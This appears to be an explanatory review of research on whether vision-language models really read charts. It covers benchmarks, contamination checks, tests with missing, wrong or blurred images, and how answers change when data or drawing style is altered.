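# Do vision-language models read the chart? How their answers respond to changes in values, order and style

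## What should change in a model's answer when a chart changes?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Its visual encoder turns the image into numbers, which a large language model processes together with the words of the prompt. In chart question answering, a VLM is given a chart and a question about it, such as a bar chart and "which is largest?", and writes an answer. This task has become a common test of VLMs because people now use them on scientific papers, financial reports and dashboards, which present much of their evidence in charts.

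Researchers usually measure chart reading with a benchmark, a fixed collection of charts, each paired with a question and a known correct answer. The score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. A high score does not establish that the model took its answers from the charts, since it may have seen the same charts in training or guessed well from the wording of the questions. One way to find out is to alter a chart and see what happens to the answer, but this requires knowing whether and how the answer should change.

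### How graders mark an answer

Words and numbers need different rules. Masry, Do and colleagues (2022), in *ChartQA*, accept a number that lies within 5% of the correct one and demand an exact match for everything else. Under this measure, called relaxed accuracy, a numeric answer counts as right when

|correct − given| / |correct| ≤ 0.05.

The rule was still in use in September 2026, when *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applied it to three benchmarks. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists several other benchmarks and models that use it. The reason it gives is that nobody can read the height of an unlabelled bar exactly.

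The 5% margin is too loose for years. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that it treats 1995 and 2008 as a match. If the correct answer is 2008, any year from 1908 to 2108 will pass. *ChartQAPro* (2025) therefore keeps the margin for quantities but requires years to be exact. The margin may be too loose for quantities too. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) reports that people's estimates from unlabelled charts fall within 2% of the true value, and it uses that as its tolerance.

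The size of the margin matters more once the chart changes, because a model that repeats the old value is still marked correct if the edit is smaller than the margin. Suppose an experimenter raises a bar from 50 to 52. A model that still answers 50 is off by 3.8%, which counts as correct under the 5% rule but wrong under the 2% rule.

### The source benchmarks

Most experiments on altered charts start from a few existing collections. ChartQA has 20,882 charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. People wrote 9,608 of its questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from written summaries of the charts.

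Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built CharXiv from 2,323 charts in scientific preprints. Its descriptive questions ask about titles, labels and ticks, and its reasoning questions require comparing or combining parts of the chart. People answered 80.5% of the reasoning questions correctly, while GPT-4o, the strongest of the 24 models tested, answered 47.1% correctly. Models have since closed that gap. By August 2026, the highest CharXiv score listed by the evaluation company Mercor was 95.3%.

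*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with 1,162 questions on charts from 184 websites. Researchers wrote all the questions without a language model's help. They required at least four possible answers to each question, which limits the score a model can get by guessing, and avoided questions that would need a tolerance margin. People answer 93% of the questions correctly. The best 2025 model on the ChartMuseum leaderboard answers 63.3% correctly, with 89.4% on questions about printed text and 52.6% on questions about the visual marks.

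Lee and colleagues designed the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) to measure how well people read charts. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 chart types, and *Testing the Test* (2024) gives the time limit as 25 seconds a question. The test was validated with 191 human participants, according to *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026). That provides little evidence that it is valid for VLMs, which may have seen the test items in training, as *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) warns.

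These collections also differ in how much a model must rely on a chart's visual features rather than its printed text. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the words and numerals printed on each chart, without showing it the question, and then answer from that text alone. It scored 74.1% on ChartQA, against 87.4% with the image, and 15.2% on ChartMuseum, against 61.3% with the image. If each bar has its value printed above it, a model can find the largest bar by comparing numerals. Editing a bar and its label then tests whether the model reads the new numeral, but not whether it can judge the bar's height.

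### Three bars and four readers

Suppose a chart has three bars without value labels, Ash at 30, Birch at 50 and Cedar at 40, and the question is "which is largest?" The correct answer is Birch, and recolouring or reordering the bars doesn't change that. Variations that leave the correct answer to the question unchanged are called answer-preserving. If Cedar is raised to 60, the correct answer to the same question becomes Cedar, so this is an answer-changing variation. A chart redrawn with altered data, like this one, is called a counterfactual chart.

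Raising Birch from 50 to 55 changes the data but not the answer to this question, so the edit is answer-preserving even though it is more than a change of style. The same edit is answer-changing if the question is "how tall is Birch?". Reordering the bars likewise changes the answer to "which bar is leftmost?" but not to "which is largest?". Whether an edit is answer-preserving or answer-changing therefore depends on both the edit and the question, so the charts alone aren't enough to classify it.

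Four hypothetical readers are given this chart. The first reads it correctly. The second saw the original chart long ago, remembers "Birch", and answers from memory without looking at the chart. The third reads heights well in the original colours, but when the colours are unfamiliar, it assumes the darkest bar is the largest. In the recoloured chart, the darkest bar is Ash. The fourth always swaps the heights of Ash and Cedar, whatever the colours or the order.

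| | Original | Recoloured | Reordered | Cedar raised to 60 | Birch raised to 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Birch | Birch | Birch | Cedar | Birch |
| Correct reader | Birch | Birch | Birch | Cedar | Birch |
| Memorising reader | Birch | Birch | Birch | **Birch** | Birch |
| Reader thrown by style | Birch | **Ash** | Birch | Cedar | Birch |
| Consistent misreader | Birch | Birch | Birch | **Ash** | Birch |

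(Wrong answers in bold.)

All four readers answer correctly on the original chart, so a benchmark containing only that chart would give them the same perfect score. Averaging over all five drawings separates the correct reader, which gets five out of five, from the other three, but those three still tie at four. Telling them apart requires looking at *which* drawing each got wrong and what it answered there.

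Recolouring the chart exposes only the reader thrown off by style. Raising Cedar exposes both the memorising reader and the consistent misreader. The memorising reader repeats its old answer, an error that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTOGRAPHER*, call a stale prediction. The misreader moves to a new wrong answer, which they call a noisy update. A stale prediction does not prove memorisation, because a reader who always saw Cedar as 15 units shorter than it is would read the new bar as 45 and also answer Birch.

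Reordering the bars catches none of the four, because a test can only find faults that its edits affect. Reordering would catch a reader who had memorised "the middle bar" instead of the name, as long as the new order moved Birch out of the middle.

Raising Birch to 55 also fails to expose the memorising reader, because the correct answer is still Birch. Suppose an experimenter makes ten counterfactual charts by drawing new data at random, and Birch stays on top in six of them. The memorising reader then scores 60% on the altered charts without looking at them. Pooling those six charts with the rest makes a reader look more responsive to the data than it is. The experimenter can leave them out, or report them separately as charts on which the answer should not change.

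Real models do have an opportunity to memorise answers. Anthropic searched the training text of its model Claude Mythos Preview and, in the system card it published in April 2026, reported finding most of CharXiv's question-answer pairs there. It then altered 100 CharXiv items by hand so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest series instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. A model that had only memorised answers would have failed most of the altered items, so this is good evidence, within the limits of 100 items, that these models don't rely on memorised answers alone. It is weaker evidence that they read the chart afresh, because where the edit changes only the question, a model that remembered the chart's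 contents could still answer.

Four models that score 92% to 95% on the original CharXiv benchmark score about 83% on Mercor's extended version. Either memorisation of the original benchmark or harder new questions could explain the drop, and the total scores do not show how much each contributed. In 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote new questions for charts from older benchmarks. The open-weight model SPHINX V2 fell from 63.2% to 28.7%, while the proprietary models they tested held up well. The researchers suspected that the open-weight models had trained on data too similar to the test. But the new questions also departed from the old templates, so the result does not show how a model responds when only the data change.

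### Holding and moving

The example shows that a model's answer should stay the same when an edit doesn't change the correct answer, and should change to the new correct answer when it does. An invariance test checks the first requirement, and an equivariance test checks the second.

Both have precedents in the testing of language models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues argued that accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how well a model performs, and they borrowed a method from software engineering that they called CheckList. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), CheckList includes an invariance test, in which the prediction should stay the same after a harmless edit, and a directional expectation test, in which it should change in a specified way. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that these tests examine the relation between two outputs,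 not whether either is correct. A reader who gave the wrong answer "Ash" for every version of the three-bar chart would therefore pass every invariance test.

A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other, as two of the four readers show. The memorising reader gives the same answer whatever changes in the chart, so changes of colour or order never affect it, but it answers wrongly once Cedar overtakes Birch. The reader thrown by style responds correctly to changes in the data as long as the colours stay the same, but fails when the palette changes. If an experimenter changed the colours and the data in the same drawing, both readers would answer wrongly and the experimenter could not tell which change was responsible, so it is better to vary one thing at a time.

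A reader can pass both kinds of test and still misread the chart. Suppose a reader adds 10 to every bar. It ranks the bars correctly, so it answers "which is largest?" correctly on all five drawings. Asked how tall Birch is, it says 60 instead of 50. An ordinary answer key catches this error, but the two kinds of test miss it. The reader still says 60 when the chart is recoloured, and it says 65 when Birch is raised by 5, which is a change of exactly the right size. Doubling every bar exposes the error without an answer key, because a correct reader's answer would double, while this reader's goes from 60 to 110 instead of 120. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) works out in general which errors a given set of edits will miss.

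## How often can a model answer without the chart, or with the wrong one?

The most direct way to test whether a VLM uses a chart is to ask the same questions without the chart, or with one from another question, and measure how far the score falls. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the right chart and 30 without it. The chart must have turned at least 50 wrong answers into right ones. The number may be higher, because a chart can also mislead a model on questions it would have guessed correctly, and the fall in the score equals the correct answers gained minus those lost.

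Removing the image takes away the evidence, but it also makes the prompt unusual, so the model may refuse to answer. A model given the wrong chart is less likely to refuse. If its score still falls, it needed that particular chart and not just any chart-like picture.

*What Do Chart Question Answering Benchmarks Measure?* (ICML 2026) compares all three conditions (matching image, no image, distractor image) on ChartQA and on a subset of PlotQA, an older benchmark of questions about plots. Across several VLMs, removing the image hurt performance most, and most consistently, on lookup questions. Performance on compositional questions, which combine several readings, fell substantially but by less, and the effect on yes/no questions varied. The distractor results suggest that lookup and compositional answers depend on the matching chart. A single score for the whole benchmark does not show these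 differences between question types.

Part of this pattern follows from how much a chart can add to each kind of question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work this out for training. A VLM learns by reducing a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They prove that the best model that ignores images and the best model that uses them differ in loss by

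H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image V. The difference is the information that the image adds. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for nine charts in ten, a chart that determines the answer adds 0.47 bits on average. If a bar is equally likely to have any of ten heights, a chart that shows its height adds 3.3 bits. Training therefore rewards a model much more for using the chart when the question is about the bar's height than when it is the yes/no question. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model can't learn from them to decline to answer in those cases.

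### What a small fall can mean

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models can answer from a question's wording or from what they already know. The researchers asked five models 23,250 questions from 18 general image benchmarks without the images, eight times each. They discarded every question that the models answered correctly more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions, which removed 40.7% of the collection.

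*Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025), which covers 23 datasets, finds that some attempts to remove such textual cues from benchmarks produced questions that a model can answer from the image without the question.

A small fall in accuracy when the figure is removed can also mean that the model reads figures badly. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 247 four-option questions about scientific figures, with and without the figure. Without it, all six scored between 30% and 35%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. With it, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 67.3%, while InternVL3.5-38B scored only 38.6%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Since both models answered the same questions and scored about the same without the figure, InternVL's small fall reflects how little it got from the figure. However, the wording of the options did help some models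 answer without the figure. When Lu and colleagues restored descriptive wording that they had trimmed from the options, three models' scores without the figure rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

This matters for any measure that divides the blind score by the full score. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ratio and reports that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, on average, across six benchmarks of medical, academic and video questions. On the CrossPanel questions, the same ratio is 51% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 87% for InternVL3.5-38B. A high ratio may therefore mean either that the questions are easy to guess or that the model reads the images poorly.

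A model's score without the image also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks. It scored lower on all three when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as though the image were there. Experimenters who tell a model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer from text alone.

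A large fall in accuracy is also limited evidence that a model reads the chart correctly, since it may need the figure and still misread it. Lu and colleagues checked the explanations that 15 models gave for their answers to 251 questions. Depending on the model, between 8% and 57% of the correct answers came with an explicit factual error about the figure.

### Seeing and recalling

In *See or Recall*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a model sees in a chart from what it already knows. Their opening example is a VLAT question about the price range of a barrel of oil in 2015. GPT-4 chose the right option without the chart and explained its choice by citing that year's oversupply and weak demand.

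Most of their experiments used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, so the scores apply only to that model. With the charts, GPT-4o answered 67.9% of VLAT questions correctly, but it got only 35.8% of the questions right with the chart and wrong without it. For ChartQA, the two figures were 84.5% and 68.5%. ChartQA asks for a written answer and offers no options, so guessing is harder.

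The gap was widest on VILA, a set of 1,103 multiple-choice questions written by a language model. GPT-4o scored 67.8% and needed the chart for only 21.2%. VILA's charts show random data, so the model cannot have remembered the values. But many of the questions ask what a chart is about, and GPT-4o could answer most of those from the text alone.

To find out where the answers came from, Li and colleagues put each VLAT question to the model in four forms. They showed or withheld the chart, and they kept or removed the context, meaning any names, years and products that could prompt a memory. To remove the context they replaced company names with letters, for instance, in both the chart and the question. They ran each form 30 times and classified the question by these rules, in this order:

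1. If the model is right with neither chart nor context, the question fails the check, because something in the options gives the answer away.
2. If it is right with the context but no chart, the question fails, because recall is enough.
3. If it is right with the chart alone but wrong once the context is restored, the question fails, because recall does harm.
4. If it is wrong with the chart alone but right once the context is restored, the question fails, because the model needed recall as well.
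5. If it is right in both chart conditions, or wrong in both, the question passes.

A question that the model never answers correctly therefore passes. A pass shows that recall made no difference to the result, but not that the model can read the chart.

The oil question failed at the first step. With its context removed, it read "What was the value range?", and GPT-4o still chose the right option in 90% of runs with no chart. Its stated reason was that this option spanned the ranges of two others. The question had seemed to show recall, but it could be answered from its options, so GPT-4's reference to oversupply is poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

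Averaging the published results for each question by chart type gives these accuracies:

| Chart type (questions) | Chart and context | Chart only | Context only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line (5) | 73% | 61% | 35% | 34% |
| Bar (4) | 57% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| Stacked bar (5) | 40% | 17% | 23% | 25% |
| 100% stacked bar (3) | 51% | 27% | 64% | 37% |
| Pie (3) | 85% | 68% | 98% | 15% |
| Histogram (3) | 61% | 58% | 18% | 18% |
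| Scatterplot (7) | 52% | 49% | 36% | 30% |
| Area (4) | 44% | 71% | 31% | 23% |
| Stacked area (6) | 75% | 54% | 55% | 36% |
| Bubble (7) | 43% | 66% | 30% | 65% |
| Map (3) | 59% | 70% | 43% | 81% |
| Treemap (3) | 100% | 81% | 75% | 43% |
| VLAT total, as published | 57.6% | 55.2% | 42.7% | 37.4% |

The table has only three to seven questions per chart type, too few to rank the types, but some differences are large. GPT-4o did better on the pie chart questions without the chart than with it, but only when it had the context. It needed the chart to answer the histogram questions. The context hurt its performance on the area chart, where it found the extreme value in 3% of runs with the context and 93% without it.

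The bubble chart and map results point to a weakness in the method. With neither chart nor context, GPT-4o scored 65% on the bubble chart questions and 81% on the map questions, so removing the context seems to have made them easier to guess. Some context also remains in a map after the labels are removed, because the shapes of the states identify them.

### Charts with random data

Li and colleagues also built VLATforge, a program that redraws the VLAT charts with random values but keeps their topics. A VLATforge chart of oil prices looks like the original but shows prices that never occurred, so having learned the real prices doesn't help a model answer questions about the chart and may make its answers worse.

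GPT-4o scored about 44% on these charts with the context and 62% without it. Without a chart, it scored 39% with the context and 38.5% without it. One chart of smartphone market shares showed Apple with the smallest share, but in some runs GPT-4o answered Lenovo, which has the smallest share in reality. It was right in 30% of runs with the company names and in every run when letters replaced them. With letters and no chart, it was right in 53% of runs, so the answer options may explain part of the perfect score. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the visualization made no significant difference.

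### Answerable blind, but answered by looking?

Li and colleagues caution that a model that can answer without the chart may still read the chart when it has one. Reading and recalling can give different answers on VLATforge's random charts, whereas the score on an ordinary chart doesn't distinguish them. GPT-4o scored 44% on the random charts when the questions included context. If it had only recalled answers, it should have scored about 39%, as it did without the charts. If it had only read the charts, it should have scored about 62%, as it did without the context. The result fits a mixture of the two, mostly recall, although the comparison is rough because removing the context also reworded the questions.

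Swapping in the wrong image can also test whether a model reads what it is shown, provided that the grader knows what the wrong image contains. Ahmed and colleagues showed ten open-weight models blank and mismatched images from ten domains, including documents and chest X-rays, and counted how often each model answered as if the image supported the question. The rate was 70% to 98% according to a grader given only the response. It fell to 45% to 88% with a grader that also had a description of the image, because that grader did not count responses that correctly described the wrong image. Both graders overstated the rate relative to human labels.

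The type of image also mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image were valid for 74% of blank images, 38% of wrong images from the same domain and 24% of those from another domain. A model that ignored the image would have had the same rate for all three.

A correct answer without the image is thus a poor reason to discard a question, at least if the aim is to find questions on which models don't use the image. Asadi and colleagues propose dropping every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, this removed 77% of the questions. Three models guessing independently at random would get at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them, so the rule must discard many questions that do require the image. The rule also skews the remaining set. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%,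 below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the wording of the remaining questions points to a wrong option. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and they offer the filtered set only for comparing the models used to filter it.

### Hiding or falsifying part of a figure

In practice, a reader is more likely to meet a figure with an illegible label or a wrong caption than one with the whole chart missing. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on such cases, using 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers. The researchers blurred one element at a time. In 228 cases, nothing else in the figure revealed the blurred element, so the correct response was to say that it was unreadable. In another 215, the model could and should have inferred the element from context, as when a missing number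 can be worked out from the scale of the axis.

They also gave the models false or unusable information of four kinds:

- a question about something absent from the chart, such as a benchmark line that nobody drew
- a question that misstates a value by 20% to 30%
- a question that the chart has no data to answer
- a caption with two or three false claims in it

For the questions, a response scored 1 if it rejected the premise, 0.5 if it hedged and 0 if it accepted the premise. For the captions, the score was the share of false claims for which the model's description followed the image instead.

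| Model | Absent element | Wrong value | No data | False caption | Admits it cannot read the blur | Correct when it fills in a recoverable blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 71% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 8% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 19% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 15% | 29% |
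| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 7% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 7% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 8% | 14% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 5% | 15% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 described intact figures almost equally well, scoring 90.2 and 91.6 out of 100, but they behaved very differently when a label was illegible. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases. When the experimenters blurred the label "Academic Funding" in one chart, it answered "Customer Support", a category not in the chart. It acknowledged the illegible element more often, 23% of the time, when asked for a general description, so a direct question seems to make it more likely to answer.

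Most models identified when a chart lacked the data to answer a question, but several answered as if a false premise in the question were true. Gemma 3 scored 0.93 on questions with missing data and 0.17 on questions about elements absent from the chart. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 30-billion-parameter one on every kind of false information.

GPT-4o wrote the false premises and graded the responses, which could have favoured some models. Oamen and colleagues had Mistral Large write a second set of premises for 50 figures and tested GPT-5.2 on both sets. GPT-5.2's caption score was 0.89 both times, and its scores on the false-premise questions were 0.80 and 0.86.

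When the rest of the figure did not reveal the blurred element, only 5% to 14% of the invented answers were correct, depending on the model. Hiding the one element a question depends on therefore makes a correct guess much less likely than removing the image from a multiple-choice test does.

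## Do answers hold when only the drawing style changes?

The same table of numbers can be drawn as many different charts, which may vary in chart type (such as bars or lines), colours, font, legend position and plotting library (the software that draws the chart). None of these choices alters the data, so a model that reads the data correctly should give the same answer for every version. Experimenters can test this invariance by re-rendering the chart, which means using a program to draw the same data in another style. They have the data, so they know the exact answers.

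### One table, 75 kinds of change

In *Unraveling the Truth*, Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024) ran an early, broad test of this kind. They redrew charts from ChartQA's data tables using Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, making 75 kinds of change, one at a time. Human checkers confirmed that a reader could still answer the questions. The resulting dataset, RobustCQA, has 400 questions, half about simple charts, which show one series of values, and half about complex charts, which show several.

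The five models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. These are their accuracies, in per cent, on the 100 questions that ask for a single reading from a complex chart:

| Drawing | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | InternLM-XComposer2 | Qwen-VL | CogAgent-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChartQA image | 94 | 89 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| Default Matplotlib chart | 67 | 43 | 51 | 17 | 17 |
| Bars with printed values | 83 | 89 | 64 | 35 | 31 |
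| Colours from one scheme | 56 | 45 | 47 | 16 | 13 |
| Legend moved | 52 | 44 | 49 | 15 | 19 |
| Logarithmic scale | 38 | 41 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Stacked bars | 36 | 28 | 36 | 14 | 13 |
| Horizontal stacked bars | 30 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 11 |

GPT-4o lost more than half its accuracy when a default Matplotlib chart replaced the original image, before anyone altered the style. Printing the values on the bars brought its accuracy back to 89%. The model had probably been reading the numbers printed on the original charts, and it did much worse when it had to judge bar heights against an axis. Redrawing the chart could also affect the results of tests that alter the data. Jiang and colleagues rebuild each original chart from code before they change its values, and a model's answer may already change at that step.

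Printing the values on the chart restored only part of the open-weight models' loss, perhaps partly because the text was small. With a larger font, Qwen-VL's score rose from 12% to 42% on bars with printed values and from 6% to 27% on line charts, while Gemini's rose only 5 points on the bars and 1 point on the line charts.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that most changes of style lower accuracy. Their results support this when compared with the original images, but much less clearly when compared with the default Matplotlib chart. On single-reading questions about simple charts, GPT-4o scored higher with 14 of the 19 other drawing styles without printed values than with the default chart. Each score is based on 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and small differences between styles could be due to chance.

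Stacking and logarithmic scales lower accuracy by too much for the drop to be noise, at least for Gemini. But they also make the chart harder to read. In a stacked bar, only the bottom segment starts at zero, so a reader has to subtract one height from another to find the size of any other segment. People also find logarithmic scales difficult. A drop in accuracy after these changes is therefore weaker evidence that a model depends on a familiar style than a drop after a change of font would be.

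### Palettes, titles and chart types

Valentim, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025), in *The Plot Thickens*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They expanded VLAT from 12 charts to 380 by redrawing its data as other chart types, in ten colour palettes, and with two kinds of title. GPT-4o and a Gemini model answered each question 20 times. (The paper names the second model as Gemini 1.5 Flash in its methods and as Gemini 2.0 Pro in its introduction.)

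The palette made no detectable difference. The models averaged between 10.0 and 10.9 correct answers out of 20 with every palette, and differences at least this large would arise 97% of the time if colour had no effect (p = 0.97). None of the 14 regressions showed an effect of any palette. However, a palette can reduce accuracy only where the reader must match a colour to a legend, and the line, bar, histogram and scatter charts in the set seldom require that.

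In RobustCQA, Gemini's accuracy on complex charts fell from 67% to 56% when all the colours came from one scheme. Of the 181 ChartQA questions that every model in that experiment got wrong, 30 involved charts with similar colours. *ChartAB* (Bansal, Soselia and colleagues, 2025) asked models to list the differences between two similar charts, and redrew each pair in five styles without changing the data. Colour affected the models' scores less than legend position or text style. Together these results suggest that a new palette does little harm as long as its colours are easy to tell apart.

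The titles had a small effect. A neutral title named the subject, such as "Global Smartphone Market Share (%)", while a suggestive one also hinted at a finding, such as "Samsung Leads, Apple Second in Global Phone Market Share". Suggestive titles lowered accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations, or about half an answer in 20, and made the models slightly more likely to decline to answer. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the models detect a conflict between the title and the picture. This seems inconsistent with their description of the titles as hinting at features the charts do have, which should, if anything, have helped the models.

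Chart type mattered most. The models answered 89% of the pie chart questions correctly in all 20 attempts, against 10% of the stacked bar questions. This comparison is unfair to stacked bars, because the two chart types show different data and come with different questions. Where the researchers drew the same data in several ways, the differences were smaller:

- For a single series over time, bars, lines and scatterplots did equally well.
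- For categories, bars and pies did slightly better than scatterplots.
- For several series, lines beat stacked bars by 0.65 standard deviations, or roughly 5 or 6 answers in 20.

They also redrew stacked bars as percentage bars, which all have the same height, and kept all the original questions. This removes the totals. Unless the chart also printed the amounts, a question about an absolute amount would no longer have an answer, and a model would be right to decline it. Redrawing a chart from the same numbers can therefore change the correct response.

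A model's average score can also stay the same when its answers change. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in each of two styles, it may have got the same 60 right both times, or it may have got 20 of those wrong in the second style and 20 others right. Knowing which happened requires comparing the answers chart by chart.

### Eight drawings of one dataset

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, made this comparison with a program called RENDEQ. It generates a dataset, computes the exact answer to a question about it, and draws the dataset in eight styles. The styles vary in plotting library, palette, gridlines, font, legend and resolution, among other things. The charts include bar, line, pie, scatter and logarithmic-axis charts, and the questions ask for values, comparisons, extremes, trends and simple arithmetic.

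They generated 350 datasets in each of three runs and tested three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B, on all of them. The main experiments used a setting that makes a model's output deterministic, so a model asked twice about the same drawing would answer the same way. Three measures summarise the eight answers for each dataset:

- **Agreement** (REA, for render-equivalence agreement) is the share of the eight answers that match the most common one. For numbers, it is the share within 5% of the median.
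- **The aggregated answer** (RM, for render marginalization) is the most common of the eight answers, or the median if they are numbers.
- **The render-flip rate** is the share of datasets on which at least one of the eight drawings produced a different answer from the others.

Suppose a model answers "Birch" for six of eight drawings of the chart with Ash, Birch and Cedar, and "Cedar" for the other two. Agreement is 6/8 = 75%, the aggregated answer is Birch, and the dataset counts as a flip. None of these calculations requires the answer key.

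The render-flip rate, the share of datasets on which a model changed its answer for at least one of eight drawings, was 59% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 64% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 73% for InternVL2-8B. These rates may not mean that answers change often, because one different answer among the eight counts as a flip. A model that departed from its usual answer on a random 10% of drawings would still flip on 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of datasets. The rate ranged from 32% on line charts to 87% on grouped bars, and chart types with higher rates tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.69 across seven types).

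### Which part of the style matters?

To find out which choices caused the flips, Khanbayov and Kurban compared pairs of drawings of the same data. The answers disagreed 45.7% of the time when one drawing came from Matplotlib and the other from Plotly, another plotting library, and 35.5% of the time when both came from the same library. This difference of 10.2 percentage points was the largest for any single choice. Labels on the bars came second, at 4.3 points, and the orientation of the bars third, at 1.9. The other 11 choices had effects too small to distinguish from zero.

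Changing the library changes the chart's layout as well as its colours, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Drawings from the same library still produced different answers more than a third of the time, although hardly any other choice seems to matter by itself. This may be because some answers are so unstable that almost any change can flip them. If so, giving two drawings the same font would hardly make their answers agree more often, because their gridlines, legends and palettes would still differ. This comparison would then show almost no effect from the font, even if changing the font alone could flip the answer.

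### When is a stable answer correct?

A model's answers can agree across drawings and still be wrong. The consistent misreader described earlier would answer "Ash" for all eight drawings of the chart where Cedar has risen to 60, so its agreement would be 100%.

Agreement is more informative if a model's mistakes are scattered. Imagine drawing the dataset in every possible style. Let P(a) be the share of drawings for which the model gives answer a, let a\* be the correct answer, and let β be the share of the most common wrong answer. Khanbayov and Kurban call the errors diffuse at level L, where L is at least 1, if

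β ≤ (1 − P(a\*)) / L.

The quantity 1 − P(a\*) is the combined share of all wrong answers, so L measures how thinly they are spread. If the most common answer overall is wrong, agreement equals β, which cannot exceed 1/L because 1 − P(a\*) cannot exceed 1. So if agreement is above 1/L, the most common answer must be correct.

The table works this out for a model that answers correctly on only 10% of drawings:

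| L | How the 90% of wrong answers divide | Agreement on the wrong answer | Agreement needed to certify (1/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One answer with 90% | 90% | Above 100%, so impossible |
| 1.5 | Two answers with 60% and 30% | 60% | Above 67% |
| 3 | Three answers with 30% each | 30% | Above 33% |

A bare majority would be more than enough if L = 3. If L = 1, the model always makes the same mistake, so even full agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

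The measured values were near the worst end of the range. On datasets where the most common answer was a wrong category, the median L was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 67%. Scatterplots made up 150 of the 215 datasets on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B settled on a wrong answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring L on generated charts, where the correct answers are known, and applying the threshold to charts without an answer key. The median values of L cannot certify an answer, because L has to hold for the individual chart, and half the charts with a wrong majority have an L at or below the median. For 27% to 31% of those charts, depending on the model, L was exactly 1. The threshold also refers to agreement over all possible drawings, which eight drawings tend to overstate. If the true shares of four answers are 50%, 20%, 20% and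 10%, the most common answer in the sample has an average share of about 54% with eight drawings and 67% with two.

High agreement was still useful evidence that an answer was correct. When a model gave the same answer for all eight drawings, that answer was correct 90.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 86.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 92.3% for InternVL2-8B. Agreement can therefore help someone decide which answers to check first, but it can't replace checking, because about 8% to 14% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

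A stable, correct answer doesn't show that the model read every value correctly. The researchers also asked the model separately for the individual values each answer depended on. It got at least one value wrong on about 80% of datasets, but still gave the correct answer on 55% to 62% of those. For example, a model can misjudge two bars by several units and still name the taller one. The researchers did not check how reliable these separate questions were, so the 80% is a rough figure.

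### Redrawing the chart or asking again

Researchers often estimate a model's reliability by resampling, which means asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and checking whether the answers agree. With RENDEQ, they can compare eight answers to one drawing with one answer to each of eight drawings, using eight model calls either way.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
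|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from one drawing, one answer | 64.4% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy from one drawing, eight answers | 64.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy from eight drawings, one answer each | 70.1% | 62.6% | 62.4% |

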